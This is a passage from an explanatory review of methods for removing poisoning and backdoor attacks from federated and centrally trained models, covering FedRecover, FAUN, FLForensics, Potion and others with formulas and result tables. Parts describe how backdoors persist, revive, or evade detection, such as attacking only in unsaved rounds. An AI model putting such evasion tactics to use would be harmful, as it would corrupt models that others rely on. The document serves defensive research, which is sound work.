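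In the one-parameter example, the honest gradient is w − 10, the learning rate is 0.5 and H is 1. In the second round, the honest clients had sent a gradient of 3, computed at w̃ = 13. The rebuilt model is at w = 5, so the estimated gradient is 3 + 1 × (5 − 13) = −5, which is exactly what the honest clients would send from a clean model. The server moves the parameter to 7.5, and in the third round the same calculation takes it to the clean value of 8.75.

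| Procedure | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 |
| Poisoned training | 13 | 11.5 | 10.75 |
| Stored honest updates only | 5 | 3.5 | 2.75 |
| FedEraser, every round saved | 5 | 6.5 | 7.25 |
| FedRecover with exact H | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 |

The server can't compute H for a real network, because it doesn't have the clients' data and the Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries. FedRecover therefore uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that estimates curvature from past changes. Whenever a client computes a real update during recovery, the server calculates how far the rebuilt model was from the original one in that round, and how far the client's new gradient was from its old one. With a single parameter, dividing the second difference by the first gives the slope H. With many parameters, L-BFGS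 builds an approximation from the last few pairs of differences, two in Cao and colleagues' experiments. It calculates only the product H·(w − w̃), without writing out the matrix.

Each client needs its own approximation. When Cao and colleagues used one shared matrix for all clients, as an earlier detection method had done, the recovered model could be almost as bad as random guessing.

### Four corrections, and what they cost

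L-BFGS relies on real updates, so the clients have to supply some. Estimation errors can also build up, because each estimate starts from a model shaped by earlier estimates. FedRecover therefore has clients supply real updates on four occasions.

The first 20 rounds are a warm-up, which gives L-BFGS its first pairs and starts the recovery on an accurate path. After that, every client computes a real update once every ten rounds. This periodic correction replaces outdated pairs and limits the build-up of errors.

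In abnormality fixing, the server asks a client for its real update if any entry in the estimated one exceeds a threshold, because a single overly large estimate could do a lot of damage. The server sets the threshold from the stored history so that, in any original round, at most one in a million entries in the remaining clients' updates would have exceeded it. Final tuning uses real updates for the last five rounds so that training doesn't end on an estimate.

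Cao and colleagues tested the corrections by leaving them out one at a time after a Trim attack. FedRecover can't run without warm-up. The table gives the test error without each of the other corrections, on MNIST and on a version of Purchase in which the model sorts customers into 100 shopping styles.

| Version of FedRecover | MNIST error | Purchase error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7% | 13% |
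| Without periodic correction | 37% | 35% |
| Without abnormality fixing | 26% | 14% |
| Without final tuning | 9% | 18% |

When the server skipped the estimates and used only the scheduled real updates, the MNIST error under Trimmed-mean rose from 7% to 61%.

In a 2,000-round recovery, each client computes 222 scheduled updates: 20 for warm-up, 197 for periodic correction and five for final tuning. That is about 11% of what retraining requires, so FedRecover can save at most about 89% with these settings. Abnormality fixing reduces the saving slightly. It happens more often when clients hold very different kinds of data, because more of the estimates then look abnormal.

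In the main MNIST example, 40 of the 100 clients were malicious and the server used Trimmed-mean with k = 20, half the number of attackers. The defence failed against this many attackers, and the backdoor's success rate reached 1.00. FedRecover reduced it to 0.01 with a test error of 0.07, matching retraining from scratch, and saved the clients 88% of the work on average. This figure excludes the server's extra work, and Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024) later found that a round of FedRecover took longer than a round of retraining (*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*).

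A server could also cut communication by retraining from scratch and having clients do more training in each round. Cao and colleagues found that when clients trained on 50 small batches per round instead of one, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover but more than 30 times as much client computation.

### Mistakes in detection

FedRecover relies on a separate detector for its list of malicious clients, and that list may be wrong. Cao and colleagues tested it with lists that omitted up to half of the malicious clients or wrongly included up to half of the honest ones. The omitted clients repeated the Trim attack whenever the server requested real updates from them.

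FedRecover had almost the same test error as retraining with the same faulty list of detected attackers, except under FedAvg when the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers. The savings hardly changed. FedRecover therefore adds little error of its own, but the recovered model may still be poisoned, because retraining with missed attackers can also produce a poisoned model.

Cao and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of rounds in which missed attackers can send anything new. However, in the other rounds, the server uses those clients' old malicious updates to estimate their new ones, so they still have some influence. The aggregation rule probably provides part of the protection, which would fit the weaker results under FedAvg. Wang and colleagues later showed that an attack aimed at the recovery process can defeat FedRecover.

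### What the mathematical guarantee assumes

Cao and colleagues also proved a limit on how far FedRecover's model can be from a retrained one. Write w(t) for the recovered model, v(t) for the retrained model and c for √(1 − ημ), where η is the learning rate. Then

‖w(t) − v(t)‖ ≤ cᵗ·‖w(0) − v(0)‖ + ηM·(1 − cᵗ)/(1 − c)

The first term is what remains of any difference between the starting models, and it shrinks every round. The second is the accumulated estimation error, where M is the largest error allowed in any one estimated update. If ημ = 0.01, c is about 0.995 and the second term approaches 200ηM, or about 200 times the effect of the largest error in a single round. With perfect estimates, M is zero and the two models converge.

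The proof assumes that the server uses FedAvg without abnormality fixing, that the learning rate is small enough, and that the detector has found every malicious client. It also assumes that each client's error function is smooth, so its gradient can't change abruptly, and strongly convex, so it curves upward by at least some fixed amount, μ, in every direction.

Strong convexity is a severe restriction. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, and with a suitable learning rate, honest training reaches it from any start, including a poisoned model. Continued honest training would therefore be enough to remove any attack. The durable backdoors of the previous section depend on directions in which honest clients' gradients barely change, and strong convexity rules these out, so the guarantee does not cover the cases in which an operator most needs recovery. Cao and colleagues acknowledge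 that their assumptions may not hold for neural networks, for which they rely on experiments.

### What the server must already have stored

Both methods depend on records that the server started keeping before it knew of any attack. FedRecover needs the model and all client updates from every round, while FedEraser needs about half as many updates if it saves them every other round. Cao and colleagues used up to 200 GB of storage in their experiments. They estimate that a system with a million clients, each taking part in 100 rounds, would need about 100 TB for ResNet-20, a small image classifier.

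A data centre can store that much, but storage grows in proportion to the size of the model. ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 parameters. A model with a billion parameters, at four bytes each, would need about 400,000 TB in the same system. *Subspace Based Federated Unlearning* says that storing past updates is impractical where resources are limited, and gives this as a reason to develop a method that doesn't need them.

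Secure aggregation rules out both methods in their standard form because it hides individual updates from the server. When the server can see the updates, storing them creates a privacy risk, since they can reveal something about the data used to compute them. This is awkward for methods that grew out of a right to erasure. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who breaks into the server after training could exploit the stored history.

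The honest clients must also still be available. Romandini and colleagues note that clients may lose their connection, run out of battery or no longer want to take part, so it is unrealistic to reproduce past rounds exactly. FedEraser can't calibrate an absent client's saved update. FedRecover can estimate an absent client's update for a while, but its approximation of H becomes outdated without new real updates.

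### Restoring an old checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from an earlier round. Restoring one takes much less storage and computation than either method, because the server needs only occasional copies of the model and no individual updates. If the server knows that the attack began in round 1,500, it can restore a copy from round 1,499 and continue with the honest clients. The restored model meets the standard because it never received the malicious contribution. The only loss is the honest training since that copy was saved, but this can be a large loss, and Romandini and colleagues warn that discarding that training may waste much of the clients' effort.

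It is usually unclear when the attack began. Once the server has identified a malicious client, it can safely go back to a checkpoint from before that client first took part. This works well if the client joined late. If the client was there from the beginning, the only safe checkpoint is the initial model, so training must start over. An attacker may also have taken over an honest person's phone halfway through training. Going back to before the phone's first round then discards good work, but there may be no evidence of when the takeover happened.

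The safe date is earlier when there are several attackers. Suppose the server picks 100 of 100,000 clients at random each round. A given client first takes part after about 1,000 rounds on average, but the first of 20 malicious clients takes part after about 50. The date may still be too late if the detector missed one of them.

An operator who knows the trigger could instead test each checkpoint and restore the last one that doesn't respond to it. But a low attack success rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is absent, as the experiments on cleaned models showed.

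In 2024, Jiang and colleagues proposed Crab, a compromise that allows recovery to start from a checkpoint malicious clients have slightly influenced. For each saved round, the server compares the clients' combined contribution with and without the malicious ones, and adds up the differences from the start of training. It then restores the latest checkpoint at which this total is no more than 30% of the honest clients' accumulated contribution, and rebuilds the later rounds with the same calibration as FedEraser.

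In experiments with 20 clients and 40 rounds of training, Crab could restart from a checkpoint between the fifth and seventh rounds when few clients were malicious, but had to go back to the second or third when half were. Even with few malicious clients, the checkpoint preserved less than a fifth of the original training.

Crab's threshold is also based on the size of the malicious contribution, which may be a poor indicator of its effect. A backdoor confined to a small share of the weights might change the model only slightly overall, so a checkpoint could pass the test and still contain it. Rebuilding from that checkpoint would have to overwrite the backdoor, and some of it could survive if it lies in weights that honest clients rarely change.

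## Editing the poisoned model instead of rebuilding it (2023 to 2026)

Rebuilding from stored updates repeats much of the original training, even though the poisoned model already contains most of what it learned from honest clients. From 2023, researchers reduced the history a server has to keep and replay, then began to correct the finished model directly. Correcting the model directly takes far less storage, but the server has to identify which parts came from the attacker without a clean version to compare against.

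### From replaying history to correcting the model

Crab falls between editing the poisoned model and rebuilding it, because it restarts from an early checkpoint. Jiang and colleagues also designed it to store less. The server keeps updates only from the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most, and within those rounds only from the 70% of clients whose updates were closest in direction to the combined update. Crab recalibrates only these stored updates, which make up 42% of all client updates.

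In a test on MNIST with half the clients malicious, a backdoor attack lowered ordinary accuracy to 46.7%. Crab raised it to 88.1%, compared with 93.3% for retraining. However, if the server did not store a malicious client's update, Crab counts its influence as zero when choosing the checkpoint. A backdoor update may well point away from the others and so not be selected for storage.

### FedUP: zeroing the weights that attackers and honest clients dispute

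Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025), in *FedUP*, gave up replaying history altogether. Their server needs only the models that clients sent in the last round before the removal, and the shared model from which those clients started. It averages the malicious clients' models and the honest clients' models separately, then gives each weight j a score:

s_j = (m_j − b_j)² · w_j

Here m_j is the weight's value in the malicious average, b_j its value in the honest average, and w_j its value in the shared model. The squared difference measures how strongly the two groups disagree, and w_j gives priority to weights with more effect on the output. Suppose the malicious average is 0.3 above the honest one for two weights, whose shared values are 0.5 and 0.05. Their scores are 0.045 and 0.0045, so FedUP removes the larger weight first. (Romandini and colleagues describe the last factor as a magnitude,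 so they probably mean the size of w_j without its sign. Otherwise large negative weights would come last.)

The server then averages the honest models and sets the highest-scoring weights in each convolutional and fully connected layer to zero. Removing 10% to 12% of the weights worked best when clients held similar data, and 3% to 6% worked best when they did not. When honest clients hold different data, their models also differ from one another, which makes it harder to remove malicious weights without removing useful ones.

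Pruning must be followed by honest training because most weights carry information from many clients, so zeroing them also removes honest contributions. The zeroed weights can then grow again without malicious updates. Pruning also disturbs a model that had converged, and Romandini and colleagues describe FedUP as a way to speed up the fading of malicious influence, which is slow with honest training alone.

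FedUP was tested on CIFAR-10 in ten configurations, with 5 to 20 clients. Before removal, the model gave the attacker's label on 73% to 93% of the malicious data. Afterwards it did so on 2% to 5%, compared with 1% to 4% for a retrained model. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. Recovery took one to three rounds, while retraining took 23 to 56.

Three simpler treatments did worse than FedUP. Ten rounds of honest training alone weakened the backdoor without removing it, and zeroing weights at random helped only a little more. Zeroing the weights that were largest in the malicious models removed the backdoor, but accuracy took eight to ten rounds to recover and sometimes never fully did. When the detector wrongly flagged an honest client, FedUP reduced ordinary accuracy by no more than two points, and the model recovered within five rounds.

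These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Romandini and colleagues report the best pruning share for each configuration, but an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't measure which share works best. They do provide a rule for estimating it from the similarity of the clients' data, and say that small errors add only a few rounds.

A more serious limitation for late discovery is that the attackers in these tests were still active when the server caught them. If an attacker left 500 rounds ago, the last round contains no malicious models to compare. FedUP may also overlook a backdoor like Neurotoxin's, which sits in weights that honest clients rarely change. Once the backdoor is in place, neither honest nor malicious clients have much reason to change those weights, so the weights' scores could be low. The backdoor tests used only a small white square as the trigger.

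Balordi, Stella and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem*, choose the weights differently. Clients compute second-order statistics, the diagonal entries of the Hessian, on the finished model. The server uses them to find and reset the parameters that contain the most information about the data to be forgotten. The server needs no stored updates, but it needs statistics about the unwanted data, and an attacker who owns that data may withhold or falsify those statistics.

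### FAUN: subtracting an exaggerated version of the attack

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, propose a method called FAUN. It uses the malicious clients' own recent updates, along with a small clean dataset that the server has collected, known as the proxy dataset. In their main setting, 20 clients train for 200 rounds and the server then identifies six of them as malicious. Recovery has four steps:

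1. For each malicious client i, the server averages the last ten updates into a single one, ḡ_i. Zhao and colleagues expect an attacker to push in a fairly consistent direction, so averaging should keep that direction and smooth out the variation between rounds.
2. The server looks for a small addition, δ_i, that makes this update as harmful as possible. It chooses the δ that gives the largest error L(w − ḡ_i − δ) on the proxy dataset, provided that the length of δ is no more than a limit ε. The search takes 30 small steps, each in a direction that raises the error.
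3. It averages ḡ_i + δ_i over all the malicious clients to get one elimination update, g*.
4. It subtracts g* while the honest clients continue training:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η·A(honest updates) − λ·g*

For the first ten rounds λ is 1, and the server recalculates δ_i and g* each round as the model changes. After that λ is 0, which leaves ordinary honest training. The whole recovery takes 50 rounds.

The formulas don't quite fit this description. Zhao and colleagues define an update as a gradient, which the server subtracts in ordinary training, so subtracting a malicious gradient again would repeat the attacker's step. The subtraction reverses that step only if the stored update is the change the client made to the parameters, as in many versions of FedAvg. With either definition, δ_i maximises the error at w − ḡ_i − δ_i, and with one malicious client, the elimination term moves the model to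 that point. As written, the term pushes the model toward poor performance on clean data, which honest training has to repair. FAUN may work partly as FedUP does, by disturbing a settled model so that honest clients can reshape it.

On all three datasets, the results were close to those from retraining. One of the datasets, AG News, consists of news articles to be sorted by topic. All figures are percentages.

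| Dataset | Accuracy after Trim attack | After FAUN | After retraining | Backdoor success | After FAUN | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.4 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 88.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| AG News | 56.8 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images after the backdoor attack was 84.4% with FAUN and 84.5% with retraining. Two elimination rounds brought the backdoor's success rate below 10%, and eight brought it below 1%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the recovery in accuracy mainly to the honest training. Their comparison with other methods does not include 50 rounds of honest training alone, or the subtraction of a random vector of the same length as g*. Either would help show how much the malicious updates contribute.

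### What each method must store

FAUN uses only the malicious clients' last updates, but those clients aren't known in advance, so the server has to keep the last ten rounds of updates from every client. For 20 clients and 200 rounds, the storage needs compare as follows.

| Method | Client updates kept | What else recovery needs | Where recovery starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRecover | 4,000 | All past shared models, occasional new updates | Initial model |
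| FedEraser, every second round | 2,000 | New training in every saved round | Initial model |
| Crab | 1,680 | Saved models, new training in the selected rounds | Early checkpoint |
| FAUN | 200 | A clean proxy dataset, 50 rounds of training | Poisoned model |
| FedUP | 20 | The last shared model, a few rounds of training | Honest clients' last models |

FAUN and FedUP save a lot of work, but neither can yet be used with secure aggregation. Romandini and colleagues point out that servers often have no dataset of their own, so clean data may also be hard to find. Relying on a short history is risky when the attack is discovered late. If a client planted a backdoor early and then behaved honestly for ten rounds, FAUN would average its honest updates and treat them as the attack.

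### Why a cheaper method can take longer

Zhao and colleagues also timed the methods on MNIST after a Trim attack. The last column divides each total by the number of rounds.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Rounds | Total seconds | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3 | 50 | 124 | 2.5 |
| Crab | 93.6 | 200 | 376 | 1.9 |
| Retraining | 97.8 | 200 | 406 | 2.0 |
| FedEraser | 95.3 | 200 | 490 | 2.5 |
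| FedRecover | 92.7 | 200 | 790 | 4.0 |

FedEraser and FedRecover were both slower and less accurate than the retraining they were meant to replace. FAUN took less than a third of retraining's time, but only because it ran for a quarter as many rounds, and its average round was slower. Fifty rounds of retraining would have taken about 102 seconds, and since MNIST is an easy dataset, the retrained model might have been quite accurate by then. Zhao and colleagues do not report its accuracy at that point.

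The 200-round setting also removes savings that the other methods rely on. If FedEraser had processed only every second round, it would have taken about 245 seconds at the same speed, much less than retraining. Zhao and colleagues also had Crab start from scratch instead of from a checkpoint.

FedRecover, by contrast, is slow because of the time the server spends on its estimates. Jiang and colleagues found that FedRecover took 2.67 seconds per round on MNIST, 82% longer than the 1.47 seconds for retraining. On CIFAR-10, where each client's training takes more computation, FedRecover took 15.14 seconds per round, only 25% longer than the 12.14 seconds for retraining.

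Researchers usually simulate the clients on their own machines, which avoids the wait for real phones to connect. If every round involving real clients took a minute, retraining for 200 rounds would take 200 minutes. On its usual schedule, FedRecover contacts all the clients in about 42 of those rounds, so it would take about 42 minutes plus at most 13 minutes of the computation measured above. FAUN would take 50 minutes plus about two minutes of computation. Its sixfold advantage over FedRecover would almost disappear, and both would be much faster than retraining.

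Unlearning can be slow even when a model was trained in one place. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 methods for removing data from such models. Most took less than a tenth as long as retraining, but L-CODEC took about eight times as long because it searches for the parameters to change separately for each example it removes.

### Evidence that unlearning leaves poison behind

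FedUP and FAUN are forms of approximate unlearning, which aims to get close to a retrained model without a guarantee of matching it. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods under conditions that favored them. They trained each model in one place, gave the unlearning method every poisoned example, and allowed it up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. None removed every type of poison, and results varied with the attack, the model and the task.

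In one attack, 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000 lowered a CIFAR-10 image classifier's overall accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining from scratch. The same effect may explain much of FAUN's recovery from the Trim attack, since most of FAUN's 50 rounds are ordinary honest training.

The same treatment usually failed against a targeted attack, in which slightly altered training images make the model misclassify one particular image. Ordinary accuracy recovered, but the planted error often remained. Another method, which reverses the training steps taken on the poisoned examples, worked better against targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. When Pawelczyk and colleagues used it after the attack on general accuracy, the classifier's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

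They also devised a test for influence that has no visible effect on the model's answers. They add random noise, ξ, to some training images and keep the correct labels. After training, they take the clean version of each image and compute g, the direction in pixel space that would most increase the model's error. They then calculate

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε_p·‖g‖)

where ⟨g, ξ⟩ measures how far the two directions agree and ε_p is the strength of the noise. If the model never encountered ξ, the values of I average zero. Training on the noisy images raises the average, and perfect unlearning would bring it back to zero.

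An auditor can use I to guess which noise the model trained on. If unlearning was perfect, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unused noise patterns should also flag only 1% of the used ones. None of the eight methods met this standard on both the image and text models, yet most had passed a standard membership inference test, which checks whether the model's error on an example is suspiciously low. A model can therefore pass a common audit and still retain traces of data that unlearning was supposed to remove, although the remaining noise in this case does no harm in itself.

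Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move the model further than the same number of ordinary examples, so reversing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. They also appear to move it at right angles to the updates from clean data, in which case no amount of clean training would move it back. This resembles the explanation for durable backdoors, whose effects lie in parts of the model that honest participants' gradients barely change. The supporting experiments used linear and logistic regression, so both reasons are less certain for deep networks.

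If the second reason is right, FAUN has an advantage over clean training because it uses the malicious updates. It also had a quarter of the original number of rounds, rather than a tenth of the computation. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test FAUN or FedUP, so their results are a reason for caution rather than direct evidence against either.

Li and colleagues obtained more encouraging results for one common kind of backdoor. They added a small patch to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and changed their labels to a single class. All but five of the methods they tested cut the attack success rate to a low level with little loss of accuracy. One of the five, FCS, left a success rate of 35%, although it had been among the best at removing the effects of swapped labels. Several other methods removed the patch backdoor but left many of the wrong labels the model had learned in the label-swapping attack.

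The image tests of Crab, FedUP and FAUN also used small fixed patches, such as a white square or a red X in a corner. Many methods can remove this kind of backdoor, so the low attack success rates in these tests are weak evidence that the three methods would remove more durable ones.

### What a test with the known trigger can show

An attack success rate near zero is good evidence that one trigger rarely works on one kind of input. If 1,000 triggered images all get the right answer, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate for similar images is below about 0.3%. The test doesn't cover a second trigger that the attacker never revealed, and an operator often doesn't know even the first.

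The success rate also measures only the model's final answer. Suppose a clean classifier gives a striped car a score of 7 for "car" and 1 for "bird", and the backdoor raises the "bird" score to 10. If editing lowers it to 6, the classifier answers "car" again and the success rate is zero. But more than half of the backdoor's effect on the score remains, and a change of just over one point would restore the wrong answer. This could explain how Min and colleagues revived backdoors in cleaned models with very little training. Balordi and colleagues similarly point out that forcing a model to give wrong answers on data it is meant to forget can leave the memorised information in place.

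Attack success rates from different papers are also hard to compare unless each is reported beside the rate for a retrained model. Li and colleagues count every triggered test image, including the 10% that belong to the attacker's chosen class, so a clean model scores about 10%, as their retrained model did. Crab's result of around 10% is similarly close to complete removal, while FAUN's 1.3% on CIFAR-10 is slightly worse than the 0.2% measured for retraining in the same paper.

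Later work gives more reason not to rely on a single test. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) considers attackers who try to reactivate the remnants of a backdoor by querying the cleaned model, without access to its parameters or training data. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a weak backdoor that grows stronger when the operator removes other, harmless data. In some cases its success rate more than doubles. A model that passes a trigger test may therefore fail the same test after a later deletion request.

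Editing may still be useful when retraining is possible but slow. An operator could deploy the edited model within a few rounds, keep watching for the attacker's label, and replace it when the retrained model is ready.

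## When some malicious clients are missed or take part in the recovery (2021 to 2026)

Like retraining from scratch, every recovery method described so far starts from a list of malicious clients supplied by a separate detector. After deployment, however, the server's only evidence of an attack may be one wrong answer. A list based on that answer may well omit some attackers, who can then take part in the recovery alongside the honest clients.

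### Tracing a wrong answer back to the clients

Retraining the model once without each client would show which clients caused a misclassification, but with 100 clients that means 100 training runs. FLForensics, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates each client's contribution from stored records. During training, the server saves the shared model and the clients' updates every ten rounds. When someone reports an input x that the model has misclassified as y, the server computes ℓ(x, y; w), the loss on x of a model with parameters w, treating y as the correct label. Planting a backdoor lowers this loss, so the server estimates how much each client's updates lowered it.

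The influence score of client i is

s_i = −Σ η·∇ℓ(x, y; w(t)) · g_i(t)

where the sum runs over the saved rounds in which the client took part, and g_i(t) is here the change to the parameters that the client proposed, scaled to length 1. The dot product of the gradient ∇ℓ and this change estimates how much the change alone would have raised the error. The minus sign makes the score positive when the error falls. Suppose the model has two parameters, the gradient is (2, −1) and the client's change is (−0.6, 0.8). With η = 1, the product is −1.2 − 0.8 = −2, so this round adds 2 to the client's score.

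An honest client can also have a high score. If y is "bird", an honest client with many photographs of birds makes the model more likely to output "bird" for any image. The server therefore computes another score, s′_i, for an unrelated input, such as an image of random pixels, again with the label "bird". The honest client scores high on both inputs, while a malicious client scores high only on the misclassified one.

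The server then groups clients with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average s is positive. It divides each remaining group's average s′ by its average s, and flags the group if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups combined. Suppose 20 malicious clients average 4 on s and −1 on s′, and 10 honest bird photographers average 3 on both. The group ratios are −0.25 and 1, and the combined ratio is 10/110, or about 0.09, so the server flags only the malicious group.

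The overall ratio is a weighted average of the group ratios, so if the server keeps any groups, at least one of them falls at or below the overall ratio, even when the wrong answer was an innocent mistake. To avoid false accusations in that case, Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether every group has similar scores on the two inputs. If so, the server treats the error as an ordinary one and accuses nobody.

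### What the theorem requires, and the error rates

Jia and colleagues prove that a malicious client's s is at least as high as that of any honest client with little data for the attacker's label. They also prove that the gap s′ − s is no larger for a malicious client than for an honest one. Both results assume that every client takes part in every saved round and that the error changes linearly for small changes in the parameters. The unrelated input must be a real example of y, although the main experiments used random inputs.

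The theorem also assumes that, in every saved round, a malicious update leaves the error on x no higher, and the error on the unrelated input no lower, than any honest update would. An attacker who behaves honestly in some of those rounds may break this condition. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem allows ties, so it doesn't guarantee that the grouping step will separate malicious clients from honest ones.

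In the main experiments, 20% of the clients were malicious. FLForensics classified every client correctly in 11 of 15 combinations of dataset and attack. It never wrongly flagged more than 3.8% of the honest clients. It missed attackers in only two combinations (two of 20 and one of eight). A version that used only s wrongly flagged 10% to 16% of the honest clients in most cases.

Clients that attack only occasionally are harder to trace. When each malicious client attacked in a random half of the rounds, FLForensics missed 10% of them, and the backdoor worked 54.5% of the time. When they attacked in a fifth of the rounds, it missed 35%, and the backdoor worked 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues argue that attackers must trade attack strength for a better chance of evading FLForensics. The figures support this, but a backdoor that works in one of five attempts could still be worth planting.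 An attacker who knew which rounds the server saves could also behave honestly in those and attack in the other 90%, so choosing the saved rounds at random would probably be safer.

Missing two of 20 malicious clients did limited harm in one test on CIFAR-10. FLForensics found the other 18, and retraining without them lowered the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%. Some of the remaining 5.6% may be ordinary errors rather than errors caused by the two missed clients.

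### Watching for sudden changes during training

*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) aims to catch attackers during training, without waiting for a misclassified input. To find backdoors in image classifiers, the server summarises how each client's update affects the model's filters, the small units that respond to patterns in an image, and picks out clients whose summaries differ from the rest. This step alone would also catch honest clients with unusual data, so the server predicts each client's next summary from its previous ones with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy observations. A client with unusual but steady data stays close to its prediction, while one that suddenly starts training on triggered images departs from it.

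This works only if honest clients' data stays the same or changes slowly. In one test, clients started with daytime driving photographs and added ones taken at dusk, then at night. FLTracer may exclude an honest client whose data changes abruptly, which Zhang and colleagues accept in order to keep poison out. A client that plants a backdoor from its first round might be harder to catch, because the server has no clean period to compare with. In the backdoor experiments, the attacks began in round 200, after the model had converged.

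Across 24 combinations of dataset, model and backdoor attack, FLTracer caught an average of 99.1% of malicious clients and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest ones. These rates are for a single round, and a client flagged in one round can return in the next, so they can't be compared with FLForensics' rates, which are for a final list. If the server permanently banned every client flagged once, and the errors were independent, it would ban about 90% of honest clients after each had taken part in 100 rounds. FLTracer's most useful output for recovery may be its estimate of when an attack began, which the server needs to choose a safe checkpoint.

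### Why retraining can plant the backdoor again

Retraining from scratch approximates a model that never received the malicious contribution, but only if the operator has found all of it. Otherwise, the remaining poison plants the backdoor again. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) named and formalised the task of repairing a model when only part of the bad data is known. It studied centrally trained models, where the operator removes individual examples rather than clients.

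They write S_m for the set of manipulated examples, S_f for those the operator has identified, and α = |S_f|/|S_m| for the share identified. Retraining leaves out only S_f, so a share 1 − α of the manipulated examples stays in the training data. In their main test on CIFAR-10, they added a small white patch to 500 of the 50,000 training images and gave all 500 the same label. Retraining brought no improvement when the operator had identified fewer than 80% of them.

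At 80%, 100 poisoned images remain, or 0.2% of the training data. Goel and colleagues saw similar patterns when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data in the first place, so 100 images are apparently enough to plant this backdoor.

Retraining gave different results for wrong labels without a trigger. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, retraining helped more as the identified share of mislabeled images rose. This is probably because the remaining wrong labels compete with correct labels on similar pictures, so removing each one gives the correct labels more influence. The white patch appears only in poisoned images, so no clean image contradicts the link between the patch and its label.

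The 80% figure need not carry over to federated learning, where a missed client can send a new malicious update in every round and scale it up. FedRecover tolerated lists that omitted half the attackers, but Cao and colleagues tested those lists with the untargeted Trim attack, and a few missed clients may be enough to preserve a backdoor. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also stresses that a simply retrained model is not the gold standard when some poison is unidentified.

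### Repairing a model from a sample of the poison

One existing method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), did remove the patch backdoor when the operator knew only 10% of the poisoned images. SSD involves no retraining. For each weight, it estimates how sensitive the model's error is to that weight, first on the known poison and then on the rest of the training data. If the ratio of the first estimate to the second is above a threshold, SSD shrinks the weight. In a simple version, it divides the weight by that ratio, so a weight with a sensitivity of 8 on the known poison and 0.02 on the rest is divided by 400.

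The undiscovered poison counts as part of "the rest", but its 450 images have little effect on an average over 49,950. A small sample is enough because all the poisoned images share one trigger, so they depend on the same few weights. Goel and colleagues found weights with ratios of around 800 for the patch. For the swapped labels, no ratio reached 200, and SSD brought no improvement. SSD also lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 8.9 percentage points.

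*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduced this damage by measuring sensitivity in a way that produces fewer extreme values, so it shrinks fewer useful weights by mistake. It also changed the rule for when to stop. It shrinks more and more weights until the model gives the attacker's labels to the known poisoned images only a fifth as often as before. Accuracy on the remaining training data is a misleading guide, because when a repaired model labels an undiscovered poisoned image correctly, the answer doesn't match the attacker's recorded label and counts as an error.

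The table shows accuracy on triggered images as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any of the poison. The first column of results averages over two datasets, three amounts of poison, and identified shares of that poison from 10% to 100%.

| Method | 10% to 100% of poison known | One poisoned image known | Ordinary accuracy lost (points, first case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 18.2 | 18.2 | 0 |
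| Retraining | 40.7 | 19.5 | 0 |
| SSD | 83.4 | 18.2 | 5.7 |
| Potion | 93.7 | 68.0 | 1.4 |

Retraining's average is raised by the cases in which the operator knows all the poison, where it works very well. When the operator knows only some of it, retraining usually scores below 40.7%. Potion did remarkably well with a single image, but its results varied between settings, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Potion took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 141 for retraining. All the figures in the table come from the same kind of white-patch trigger, which suits a method that looks for a few unusual weights.

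### When the choice of examples matters more than the share

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one misclassified input, as FLForensics does, but traces the error to training examples rather than clients. The method estimates each training image's influence on the wrong answer, then blurs, rotates or recolours the misclassified image, pairs it with a random label, and estimates the influence again. The influence of poisoned images tends to fall sharply under almost every alteration, while that of clean images mostly changes little or follows no clear pattern. The operator removes the images whose influence falls consistently and retrains the model.

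This brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets, but it discarded many clean images. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues flagged 99.1% of the 500 poisoned images but also about 2,300 clean ones, so only 17.6% of the flagged images were poisoned.

Against an attack called Witches' Brew, which subtly alters images without changing their labels, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poison on CIFAR-10. Removing that fifth cut the attack's success rate to zero, while removing the other four fifths left it at 100%. To stop a different attack, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, the operator had to find nearly all the poisoned examples. An operator who doesn't know the type of attack therefore can't tell how many of the poisoned examples must be found.

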